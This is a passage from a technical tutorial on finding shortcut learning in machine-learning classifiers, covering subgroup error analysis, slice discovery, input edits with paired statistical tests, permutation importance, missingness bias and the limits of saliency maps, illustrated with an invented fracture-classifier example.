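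A shortcut lowers accuracy for particular combinations of cue and label, so the formula must account for those combinations. If the makers fitted the fracture results with only one effect for the tag and one for the label, weighting each subgroup by its size, the formula would give all four accuracies as between 92.7% and 94.7%, hiding the 56% accuracy for untagged fractures. Herlihy and colleagues' method can recover such a result because it includes a separate indicator for each subgroup, although its penalty still pulls extreme values towards the average.

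### Finding subgroups that nobody has labelled

If nobody has recorded which X-rays carry the tag, the makers can start by comparing a random sample of errors with a sample of correct cases that have the same labels. The tag is missing from 22 (71%) of the 31 X-rays where the fracture classifier misses a fracture, but from only 28 (6%) of the 469 where it finds one. Someone who views the two groups side by side will probably notice the difference. Matching by label is essential here because the difference hardly shows when all the errors are pooled. Of the 63 errors, 32 have the tag and 31 do not, which is almost the same even split as in the whole test set.

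*Slice discovery* automates part of this search. A *slice* is a set of inputs that have something in common, and slice discovery looks for slices on which the model does badly. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps. Software represents each image as a list of numbers, often taken from the network's internal activity, and may compress the list. It then groups images with similar numbers and ranks the groups by the model's performance. A person looks at the worst groups and tries to describe what the images share.

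Olesen and colleagues applied their own version of the method to a network that detects atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. ECG cables seemed to be visible more often in some slices than in others, so they labelled 100 images from the slice where the network performed best and 100 from the slice where it performed worst. Among patients without the condition, cables appeared in 95% of the images from the worst slice and 10% of those from the best. Among patients with the condition, the figures were 50% and 99%. A network that treats cables as a sign of atelectasis would produce this reversal.

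People often misread slices. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), 15 computer science students described where an object detector failed. A description counted as correct if the detector's accuracy on other images that fitted it was at least 20 percentage points below normal. Descriptions based on a random sample of errors were correct 35% of the time. Those based on slices from two discovery methods, PlaneSpot and Domino, were correct 49% and 73% of the time, though only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from the two methods. A description is therefore a hypothesis to test on fresh data.

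### How CB-SLICE works

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) connects the description of a slice to the model's own computation. It requires a *concept bottleneck model*, a network that first estimates whether named concepts are present, such as a bird's size or a lake in the background, and then chooses a class from those estimates. The method examines only the validation images that the model got wrong, in three steps.

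1. It finds the concepts that contribute most to the errors. It sets a concept's estimate to "absent" and then to "present", and measures how far the class probabilities move each time. It weights the two shifts by how likely the model thought each value was, averages them over the misclassified images of each class, and keeps the concepts with the highest averages.
2. It groups the images by their estimates for these concepts. The grouping favours slices whose members share both the true concepts and the model's estimates of them, so that the images in a slice went wrong in the same way.
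3. It changes the concepts again and measures how much this affects an image's probability of belonging to its slice. The concepts with the largest effect become the slice's description, which also indicates whether the model estimated them correctly.

Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets with known weak groups, such as landbirds on water. For each known group, they took the ten most typical images from the best-matching slice and counted how many belonged to the group. On Waterbirds, the share was 83% for CB-SLICE and 62% for Domino when the two parts of the model were trained together. CB-SLICE matched or beat the other methods on all four datasets.

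One slice contained landbirds that the model misclassified as waterbirds after wrongly predicting that they were medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone did not explain its errors. A table of background by label would not have shown that size played a role.

These results depend on a concept list that includes the cue to be found. The list for Waterbirds included the background, which was the cue the method was supposed to find. To use the method, the makers of the fracture classifier would have to train a concept bottleneck model and label its training images, and they could identify the tag this way only if they had put it on the list.

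*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) reduces the labelling work by having a GPT model propose attributes and label every image with them. It then computes accuracy for every combination of attributes that covers at least ten images. For three classifiers of five kinds of bear, it found 1,086, 499 and 384 combinations of three attributes with accuracy more than 20 percentage points below the overall figure. Some of these are probably false alarms, because so many small groups of images were tested.

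### No agreed right answer

Researchers disagree about how to judge slice discovery, because real data come with no complete list of the slices a method should find. Most tests check whether a method recovers groups defined in advance. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, object that these groups depend on the recorded attributes, which may miss real patterns of failure. *GH-ESD* (2025) adds that one broad slice and several narrow ones can describe the same errors. A method may find "blond men" where the benchmark lists "young blond men", and its score then depends on the rule for matching them. When a slice matched no known group, Konforti and colleagues could judge it only by looking at it. In one such slice, a model that added two handwritten digits had read a 3 as a 2, which seems to be a real discovery but did not improve the method's score.

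Yu and colleagues propose a measure of slice quality that needs no predefined groups. They link each image to the images most similar to it and calculate the average number of links within a slice, reasoning that images in a good slice resemble one another. Their discovery method looks for slices with both many links and large errors, and it did better than three earlier methods on a benchmark with predefined groups. But on the part of the benchmark built from misleading correlations, which is closest to shortcuts, only 47.4% of its ten top-ranked images belonged to the intended group, compared with 36.2% for Domino.

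A description may also fit the images in a slice without being correct. Johnson and colleagues found no significant association between how many images in a slice fitted a student's description and whether the description was correct. They suggest that, because the software selects images with errors, it may return the few snowy photographs on which a model failed even if the model does well on snowy photographs in general.

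### Other explanations for a gap

A shortcut is only one possible cause of low accuracy in a subgroup. Olesen and colleagues also list too few training examples, a harder task, and noisier images or labels. If the hospital with the tag treats serious accidents while the others mostly see hairline cracks, untagged fractures would be harder to detect, and even a classifier that ignored the tag would miss more of them. Wrong labels could explain the other weak subgroup if doctors at the tagging hospital had recorded some real fractures as "no fracture". Each explanation accounts for only one of the weak subgroups, which makes the shortcut more likely, but the two explanations could both be true.

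A radiologist can re-read the X-rays with the tag covered and grade how hard each one is. The makers can then correct the labels and compare tagged and untagged fractures of the same difficulty. Comparing models gives weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues found that the worst tenth of slices overlapped by 86% on average among four object detectors, which they attribute to the difficulty of the task. For the three bear classifiers the overlap was 31%, which suggested problems with the training data. However, a large overlap does not rule out a shortcut, because models trained on the same data can learn the same one.

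Balancing the test data is a more direct check. Several studies had found that networks for detecting pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, performed differently on men and women. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) had also reported an AUC of 0.85 for X-rays with chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition, and 0.77 for those without. Olesen and colleagues suspected that drains explained the difference between the sexes. In one of their datasets, 23.0% of men without pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women without it. The difference in AUC between the sexes was significant in the original test data, but not when drains were equally common in both. This suggests that the drains caused much of the difference, although a non-significant result does not rule out a remaining difference.

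Finding no gap calls for the same caution. Herlihy and colleagues detected no difference between diabetes subgroups in the share of high-risk patients that a model missed. Because the confidence intervals were so wide, the researchers attributed this result to small samples and did not conclude that the model worked equally well for everyone.

### Cues without counterexamples

Comparing errors cannot reveal that a classifier relies on a cue if that cue always agrees with the label in the test data. Suppose that all 500 X-rays with a fracture had the tag and none of the others did. A classifier that read only the tag would make no errors, just like one that recognised every fracture from the bone. Worst-group accuracy would not show the problem, because two of the four subgroups would be empty and *Inference Dynamics*, for example, takes the minimum only over groups that contain inputs. The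 makers should therefore keep empty subgroups in the table and mark them as untested.

Slice discovery has the same weakness when it works only from existing errors. Chen and colleagues try to predict weak slices that the validation data do not contain. They replace one attribute of a known weak slice with a similar one, or ask a language model which combinations are likely to cause trouble. One image classifier performed 7.6% worse than overall on slices predicted the first way and 18.4% worse on those predicted the second way. Testing such a prediction still requires images that fit it. A later section describes BEE, a method that looks for cues that cannot be found from errors. The makers can also produce the missing counterexamples by erasing the tag from X-rays with a fracture and adding it to X-rays without a fracture.

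## Changing the input to see whether the prediction changes

An *input edit* changes one cue in an input without changing the correct label. If someone erases the hospital's tag from an X-ray and the classifier's answer changes, the erasure must have caused the change, because the patient, the bone and the machine are the same. A gap in error rates between tagged and untagged fractures is weaker evidence, because the hospitals, rather than the people testing the model, determined which X-rays carry the tag. They did not do so at random, so the patients in the two groups may also differ in other ways, such as how badly they broke the bone.

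### Removing, adding and swapping a cue

The makers can remove a cue, add it where it was absent, or swap it for another of the same kind. Removing the tag from X-rays with fractures shows whether the classifier's correct answers depended on it. Adding it to X-rays without a fracture shows whether it can cause false alarms. Replacing it with another hospital's tag shows whether the classifier responds to this tag or to any printing in the corner. Swapping the tag also keeps the X-ray looking ordinary, whereas erasing it can leave a smudge.

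Painting over any part of an X-ray may slightly change the classifier's prediction. The makers therefore also try a *control edit*, a change of similar size that leaves the suspected cue (here, the tag) intact, and check whether removing the tag has a larger effect.

In the fracture example, whose numbers are invented, the makers edit the two large subgroups, on which the classifier was 98% correct.

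| Edit | X-rays edited | Correct before | Still correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint out the tag | 450 fractures with the tag | 441 | 261 |
| Paint out an equal patch elsewhere | The same 450 | 441 | 437 |
| Paste in the tag | 450 without a fracture or tag | 441 | 252 |

The model loses 180 correct answers when the tag is painted out and 4 after the control edit, so the tag itself accounts for about 176. Pasting in the tag makes 189 of 441 correct answers (43%) wrong. Adebayo and colleagues use this kind of percentage to score how strongly a model relies on a cue (see the next section).

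These results also show that harder cases and wrong labels explain little of the gap in accuracy. Painting out the tag does not make a fracture harder to see, yet it lowers accuracy from 98% to 58%, close to the 56% for fractures that never had a tag. Pasting the tag into X-rays without a fracture lowers accuracy to about 56%, close to the 54% for those that originally had the tag.

The classifier still finds 261 fractures without the tag, so it must use something else as well. The tag may have influenced those answers too. If erasing the tag lowers the predicted probability of a fracture from 99% to 60%, the answer stays the same even though the classifier used it. The makers should therefore record probabilities as well as answers.

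A control patch over the bone removes real evidence, which makes the tag look less important. A black patch on a black margin doesn't change the image, so it can't show the effects of painting. The makers can try several positions that avoid the bone but contain some detail, and report all the results. The patch's shape may matter too. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) compares masking suspected regions of an image with masking random ones. On a finer grid, random masking sometimes lowered performance more, a possible sign, according to the paper, that masking had made the images abnormal. A control made of scattered fragments is probably a poor match for one compact tag.

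The makers also need to check that the tag is completely gone, because a network may still use a faint outline that a person would overlook.

### Comparing each image with itself

The model answers each X-ray once before the edit and once after it, and the makers should compare these answers in pairs. *McNemar's test* does this for answers that are right or wrong. It ignores X-rays whose answers stayed right or stayed wrong, and counts the answers that went from right to wrong (*b*) and from wrong to right (*c*). If the edit had no systematic effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that *b* + *c* tosses would split at least as unevenly as *b* to *c*.

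Suppose a model gets 405 of 450 images right, and an edit turns 10 right answers wrong and no wrong answers right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all ten would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002. A test that treated the results as coming from two unrelated sets of images would compare 90.0% with 87.8% and give a p-value of about 0.29. This p-value is larger because the test allows for the second set containing harder images by chance, which can't happen when both sets contain the same images.

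For the fracture classifier, the totals alone show that chance cannot plausibly explain the effect of painting out the tag. The classifier was wrong on only 9 tagged fractures at the start, so the edit can have turned at most 9 answers from wrong to right, and it must have turned at least 180 from right to wrong. The control edit's most uneven possible split is 4 to 0, which gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, so its small effect could easily be chance. The makers can also use the test to compare the two edits directly, by pairing each X-ray's answer without the tag with its answer under the control patch.

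### Editing text

Removing a word can change a sentence's meaning and therefore the correct label. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) uses a five-step method to automate the editing and check each edit for this problem. Its main test used two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on MNLI, a collection of premise and hypothesis pairs similar to SNLI.

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes cues. It writes each cue as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. One such line checks whether the hypothesis contains a word like "no", "not" or "never".
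2. Software runs the code on 5,000 training examples and tests each cue's link to each label, using Fisher's exact test and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It repeats the test on examples held back for the purpose. After this and the removal of duplicates and faulty code, 10 of 625 candidates remained.
3. A screening step compares errors. It takes examples where the cue is present but points to the wrong label, and checks whether the network gives that label more often than it does when the cue is absent.
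4. GPT-4o edits examples that contain the cue, changing as little as possible. The cue's own code confirms that the cue has gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the correct label is still the same. Rejected edits go back to GPT-4o with comments for another attempt.
5. Software measures how far each edit shifts the network's probability for the label linked to the cue.

A *paired t-test* then checks whether the average shift could be chance. If Δⱼ is the probability after edit *j* minus the probability before it, the test computes

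t = Δ̄ / (s/√n),

where Δ̄ is the average shift, s the standard deviation of the shifts and n the number of pairs. A value of t far from zero is unlikely to arise by chance. Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as used if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the p-value is below 0.01.

All 10 cues passed the error screening on both networks, but the edits confirmed only 9 on BERT and 6 on RoBERTa. The verdicts were the same in three training runs. Three of the confirmed cues measured how many words the premise and hypothesis share, which predicts entailment. Removing them lowered BERT's probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points. Another cue, a word like "is" or "there" in the premise combined with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis, predicts contradiction with an odds ratio of 5.4. Removing it lowered BERT's probability of contradiction by about 7 points but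 had almost no effect on RoBERTa, although both networks had the same training data and edits. From the error gaps alone, RoBERTa would have appeared to use this cue.

The cue that failed on both networks paired a word like "always" in the premise with one like "never" in the hypothesis. It had the highest odds ratio, 10.0, and Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as evidence that a strong link in the data does not guarantee that a network uses the cue. The principle is right, but this cue is a poor example because the test doesn't settle whether BERT uses it. Only 27 pairs were available, and BERT's average shift of 7.4 points was larger than the shifts for two of the confirmed cues. With 90 pairs and the same average and spread, t would have been about −3.0 instead of −1.64, which is enough to pass.

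A test on film reviews gives better support for the principle. Words such as "superb" and "stupid" predicted whether a review was positive or negative, with an average odds ratio of about 5. Thirteen of these cues, across two collections of reviews, occurred often enough to test on BERT. The edits confirmed none of them, and the average shifts in BERT's predictions were below 1 percentage point, though this was a single training run. Each edit had to leave a positive review positive and a negative one negative, so GPT-4o presumably replaced "superb" with other praise. The result suggests that BERT does not depend on these particular words, but it may well depend on words of praise in general.

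The edits are the weakest part of the method. A person checked 100 accepted edits, and the correct label still applied to 94 of them, but to only 45 of the 50 from MNLI. Some edits had weakened "never" to "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into a neutral pair. If one edit in ten did this, and a network correctly lowered its probability of contradiction from nearly 100% to nearly 0 each time, the average would fall by about 10 points even if the network used no shortcut. Several confirmed shifts were smaller than that. Changed labels are unlikely to explain the shifts for cues that affected only BERT, because RoBERTa received the same edits. For the other cues, control edits that rewrote the sentences just as heavily but kept the cue would help to show whether changed labels caused the shifts.

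When an example contained several cues, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured shift is an upper bound on each cue's effect. In a separate test on online comments, removing interjections along with other cues lowered the probability BERT assigned to "toxic" by 24 points. When GPT-4o removed only the interjections, the effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.068).

### Silence in fake speech

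Detectors of synthetic speech can rely on a cue that contains no speech. Müller and colleagues showed in 2021 that genuine recordings in ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection for training such detectors, have longer silences at the start and end than fake ones. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, tested whether detectors use this by adding four seconds of silence or noise to recordings. They measured the detection cost, a weighted combination of missed fakes and false alarms, and reported its relative change:

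δ = (cost after the edit − cost before) / cost before.

When Rubio and colleagues added silence to the start of the fake recordings, one detector's cost rose from 0.004 to about 0.26, a relative increase (δ) of 64. The cost of another detector, whose training had included recordings with the silence trimmed off, rose from 0.203 to about 0.30, a δ of 0.49. The δ values exaggerate the contrast because the first detector's cost was so low to begin with. Its cost rose more, but the two detectors ended up with similar costs. Rubio and colleagues call the detectors trained with trimming "fully decoupled" from the cue, which is too strong, since adding silence or noise to the fakes raised the second detector's cost by 36% to 49%.

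The detectors took in only about four seconds of sound, so silence at the start may have pushed out much of the speech. Silence at the end should have left more of the speech, but δ for the first detector was still 44. A similar detector trained on a larger collection still had a δ of about 16 for silence at the start. The added training data had the same difference in silence between genuine and fake recordings.

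Another of their edits, filtering out all sound below 2 kHz, raised the cost for every detector, with δ between 4 and 71 when they filtered both genuine and fake recordings. Much of the sound of speech lies in that range, so the filter probably also removed the traces that distinguish fake speech from real. A drop in performance reveals a shortcut only if the edit preserves the evidence the detector should use.

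Elabid and Arar (2026) made the opposite edit in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* They trained a small classifier on the output of each of the 12 layers of WavLM Base, a speech network, then trimmed the silence from the test recordings only. The equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the rate of missed fakes equals the rate of false alarms, rose by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer.

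They also found that adding silence changes the numbers WavLM computes for the speech itself. An early step rescales each recording by its average and spread over time, and padding with zeros changes both. Trimming must affect this step too, so part of the rise in errors may come from the rescaling. But the effect of trimming differed greatly between kinds of fake. Errors rose by 17 to 24 points for one kind and fell slightly for another, whereas a general disturbance would probably have affected them more evenly.

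### Shuffling the columns of a table

In a table, a cue is often a column, and the usual edit is to shuffle it. Each row receives the value from another row, so the column keeps the same values overall but loses its connection to the rest of the table. *Permutation importance* is the resulting increase in a model's average error:

Iⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ℓ(f(xᵢ with column j shuffled), yᵢ) − ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)].

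The result can be hard to interpret when columns carry the same information. Suppose the target equals the column x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. Both columns have variance 1. The model f = 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ then has a squared error of 0.

Shuffling x₁ gives each row a random value x₁′ in that column and leaves x₂ equal to the original x₁. The prediction becomes 0.5·x₁′ + 0.5·x₁, which misses the target by 0.5·(x₁ − x₁′). The difference between two independent values has variance 1 + 1 = 2, so the average squared error is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Shuffling x₂ alone gives the same result. Shuffling both columns together gives each row a matching pair from another row, so the prediction becomes x₁′ and the average squared error is 2.

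Deleting x₁ and training a new model gives a different answer, because the new model can still predict perfectly from x₂ alone, so the error does not rise. If the makers delete both columns, the best remaining prediction is the average of the target, and the error rises by 1.

| Change | Added squared error | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle one column | 0.5 | How much does this model depend on the column? |
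| Shuffle both together | 2 | How much does this model depend on what the columns share? |
| Refit without one | 0 | Would a new model do worse without the column? |
| Refit without both | 1 | Would a new model do worse without the shared information? |

Suppose a model's inputs include the patient's hospital, which its makers do not want it to use, and the serial number of a machine that never leaves that hospital. A model refitted without the hospital column would predict just as well, because the serial number still identifies the hospital. Someone could wrongly conclude that the original model ignored the hospital. Deleting the column would not prevent a new model from using the hospital, either. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) recommends shuffling related columns as a group and repeating the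 shuffle to see how much the result varies.

They also point out that measuring only the increase in error can miss a column that the model uses without benefit. In one of their simulations, the target was unrelated to all 20 columns, but the model had overfitted and its predictions depended on them. Shuffling a column did not raise the error on test data because the predictions were already no better than guesses. To find out whether the model uses a column at all, the makers should measure how much the predictions change as well as how much the error rises.

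### Rows that could not exist

Shuffling can also create impossible rows. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a table with columns for sex and pregnancy, where shuffling produces pregnant men. The model then has to extrapolate, or predict for cases unlike any in its training data, and the results may be poor evidence of how it makes predictions for real patients.

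The problem appeared in a simulation where the target depended on ten columns by known amounts. Two columns had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and three others affected the target just as much. Shuffling ranked the correlated pair above those three for both random forests and neural networks, and often above a column that mattered more. The ranking was correct for a linear model, which extends the same straight-line relationship to the impossible rows that shuffling creates. The flexible models gave erratic predictions for those rows.

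*Conditional shuffling* avoids such rows by exchanging values only between rows that are alike in the other columns. A pregnancy entry could move from one woman to another but not to a man. In the example with two identical columns, x₂ determines x₁, so conditional shuffling changes nothing and gives x₁ an importance of 0. This importance measures what a column adds for this model beyond the other columns. In practice, conditional shuffling requires a good estimate of how the columns depend on one another.

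Researchers disagree about which error is worse. Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional shuffling or refitting. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, object that these methods make correlated columns look far less important than they are, which they consider just as serious. Their alternative makes small changes to a column, which keeps rows close to real data, and adds up the effects on the prediction. For a model that adds the columns' contributions together, a column's importance is the variance of its contribution, which is 0.25 for both x₁ and x₂. For finding unintended features, a false zero is probably the worse error because it could end the investigation, while a falsely high score only leads to another check.

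*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) describes a test for whether ordinary shuffling is safe for a given column in a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Each tree sorts a row into a group of similar training rows and bases its prediction on them. If a shuffled row is far from the training rows in its group, the forest is extrapolating. Some distance is normal, so Foote and Krizanc add a column of random numbers before training as a baseline, which serves the same purpose as a control edit. They shuffle the real column and the random column separately and compare the resulting distances row by row. A small p-value means that shuffling the real column makes the forest extrapolate more than shuffling an unrelated one does.

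In simulations with two columns correlated at 0.75, their p-values were about 0.0001 to 0.0002, while the median for each unrelated column was well above 0.5. The test also detected two columns that depended on each other without being correlated. It became unreliable as the number of columns grew towards 250, because all rows in a table that wide are about equally far apart. Foote and Krizanc suggest combining columns first in such cases.

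### When a blank patch is itself a strange input

Blanking out part of an image also creates an input unlike the training data. The resulting systematic distortion of the model's predictions is called *missingness bias*. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a network correctly classifies as containing a tumour. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the network's prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Someone who took this result at face value would conclude that the network had found the tumour by looking at the wrong part of the brain.

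To measure the bias, they blank out random parts of many inputs and compare how often the model gives each answer before and after. If p_c is the share of whole inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q_c is the share of blanked ones, the bias is

Σ_c q_c ln(q_c/p_c).

The bias is zero when the shares stay the same. If a model predicts "tumour" for half of the whole scans but only a fifth of the blanked ones, the bias is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. The measure detects only an overall shift towards some classes, so it would also be zero if blanking changed many predictions but equal numbers in each direction.

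One remedy is to replace the missing part with something realistic. This is easy for the fracture tag, because the makers can extend the dark background over it and get what looks like an ordinary untagged X-ray. Removing a pacemaker from a chest X-ray is harder, because someone has to invent the tissue behind it. Image generators can do this but may introduce other changes. For example, a generator that has learned that people with pacemakers tend to have enlarged hearts could shrink the heart while removing the device. The makers can test for such changes by having the same generator repaint a similar area that contains no device. Simpler replacements are less dependable. Sridhar and colleagues replaced parts of images with the average pixel value and deleted words from text, and the results were inconsistent across their datasets.

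Developers can also try to reduce the bias by retraining the model on partly blanked inputs or redesigning it to accept missing parts. Retraining often reduced the bias considerably, but the retrained model may not use the same cues as the original. Built-in support for missing values made the bias worse on two of the medical tables that Sridhar and colleagues tested.

Their own method, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and corrects its output. It replaces the network's class scores, z, with Wz + b, choosing W and b so that the corrected predictions on blanked inputs match the network's original predictions on whole inputs as closely as possible. This takes little computation, and it often reduced the bias more than retraining did. But MCal treats every changed prediction as a distortion to undo, even when the prediction changed because the blanking removed something the network was using.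 If the makers of the fracture classifier fitted the correction on X-rays with the tag erased, the correction would tend to cancel the effect they were trying to measure. They would have to fit it on X-rays with other parts blanked out.

For one small tag, the control edit already gives a reasonable estimate of the bias. The bias appears slight, since only 4 of 441 answers were lost. Editing the image is less practical for cues spread throughout it, such as the traces of a particular scanner. In *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026) instead removed such a cue from the internal activity of a network that identified Parkinson's disease from brain scans collected at nine sites. Removing information about the site lowered the network's AUC from 0.74 to 0.65, while removing information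 about the patient's sex changed it by only 0.004.

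## Using saliency maps and knowing their limits

A *saliency map* is a picture or list of scores estimating how much each part of an input mattered to one prediction. It can draw attention to cues that nobody has thought of, which input edits can't test. For example, a bright patch in the corner of a map could point to a printed tag. But the estimates can be wrong, and some popular methods produce convincing pictures that depend very little on what the model has learned.

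### Gradients and noisy copies

A classifier computes a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest. The simplest map takes the score S_c of one class c and calculates how fast it would change if each pixel xᵢ became slightly brighter. This rate is the gradient:

Mᵢ(x) = ∂S_c/∂xᵢ.

The resulting map usually looks speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that the gradient fluctuates too sharply to mean much at any single point. When they altered an image too slightly for a person to notice, the gradient for one pixel still jumped up and down. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image, compute a map, repeat this with fresh noise, and average the n maps:

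M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ),

where εₖ is the noise in copy k. Noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well for them, and more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

They had no correct maps to compare with, so they judged the results by eye, partly by whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. This is a poor standard for finding shortcuts, because a correct map for a wolf classifier that relies on snow would highlight the snow.

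Display settings also change what a map appears to show. A few extreme pixels can leave the rest of the map almost black unless the software caps them. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's own value, which makes the map look sharper but hides any pixel with the value 0, however much it matters. The makers should choose such settings before they look at any maps.

### Integrated gradients

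A gradient can also be zero for an input that strongly affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. Similarly, a classifier that relies on the tag may be so certain of a fracture that making the tag slightly fainter doesn't change its output.

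Their method, *integrated gradients*, starts from a baseline x′ that stands for an absence of information, often a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and accumulates the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the real input x. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), so the user can check the arithmetic. Software replaces the integral with a sum, typically of 20 to 300 steps. If the total is wrong, the sum needs more steps.

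Suppose that a model has two inputs, x₁ for the tag and x₂ for the broken bone, and that either is enough for a full score:

F = min(1, x₁ + x₂).

The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), so the output rises from 0 to 1. At the input itself, x₁ + x₂ is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so both gradients are 0. On the path from the baseline, both inputs equal α and their sum is 2α. The gradient for each input is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that, so each integral is ½. Each input gets a score of 1 × ½ = ½, and the two scores add up to 1, which matches the rise in output, as it should.

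Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function min(x₁, x₂) with the same baseline and the input (1, 3). On the path, x₁ is α and x₂ is 3α. The output always equals x₁, so integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Yet setting either input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Another method, which adds the inputs one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each a score of ½. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

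| Function and input | Gradients | Integrated gradients | Drop in output when one input is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | 0 and 0 |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Both functions use both inputs, but every column contains a zero. So a low score on a saliency map doesn't prove that the model ignores that part of the input.

The baseline can also hide pixels that the model uses. If the baseline is black, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel in the image, so that pixel's score is zero too. The fracture classifier may predict "no fracture" partly because the corner of an X-ray is empty, but a map with a black baseline cannot show this.

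The method can still reveal unexpected cues. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. The network sensibly used the phrase "how many" as evidence for a numeric answer, but it also used the name "charles" as evidence for a yes-or-no answer.

### Covering or removing patches

*Occlusion* covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the probability of the chosen class falls. Each covered patch is a small input edit and, like other input edits, may itself disturb the model.

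Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, delete parts of the image instead of covering them. A vision transformer is a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them as a list, so it can run with one patch missing. They delete each of an image's 196 patches in turn and record how much the probability of the correct class falls. They then draw a box around the object and divide the average influence of the patches outside the box by the average influence of those inside. A second ratio compares the largest influence outside the box with the largest inside. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model relies on something other than the object. A small hospital tag might hardly affect the first ratio but could greatly raise the second.

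The box has to be right for the task, and the ratios cannot reveal a misleading cue inside it, such as a metal screw in a bone. Deleting one patch at a time can also miss a tag that spans two patches, if either half alone is enough for the network to make its prediction. Kang and colleagues found that networks of the same design differed widely in how much they relied on cues outside the object, depending on how they were trained.

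### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some maps barely depend on the model they are meant to explain. The researchers computed a map for a trained network, replaced the weights of its top layer with random numbers, and computed the map again. They repeated this for each lower layer in turn until no learned weights remained. A map that reflects the learned weights should change substantially as they are replaced.

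Maps from plain gradients changed when the network was randomized, as did those from GradCAM, a coarser method that works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while working backwards through the network, produced almost the same map from a fully random network as from the trained one. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without a trained model.

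Integrated gradients maps lost their correlation with the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but only when the scores kept their signs. With absolute values, the maps stayed similar to the original, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had been randomized. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the image appears in the map whatever the network is doing.

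Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but performed no better than chance on new images. Even so, a person could have mistaken their integrated-gradients maps for genuine explanations.

In the fracture example, the printed tag has sharp edges on a dark background, so a method that mostly outlines edges would highlight the tag whether or not the classifier used it.

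Researchers still run the randomisation check but sometimes conclude too much from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the layers of its own network, found that the maps changed a great deal, and concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result shows only that the maps depend on the weights, which they could do while still highlighting the wrong regions.

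### Planted tags, stripes and blur

A stronger test uses models whose cues are known. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in three collections of images: hand X-rays sorted by the child's stage of development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. In each case they tied one cue to one class, for example by pasting the tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

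They then used a *spurious score* to confirm that the models had learned the cue. They took images without the cue that the model did not assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and measured the share that the model then assigned to that class. They counted a model as reliant on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

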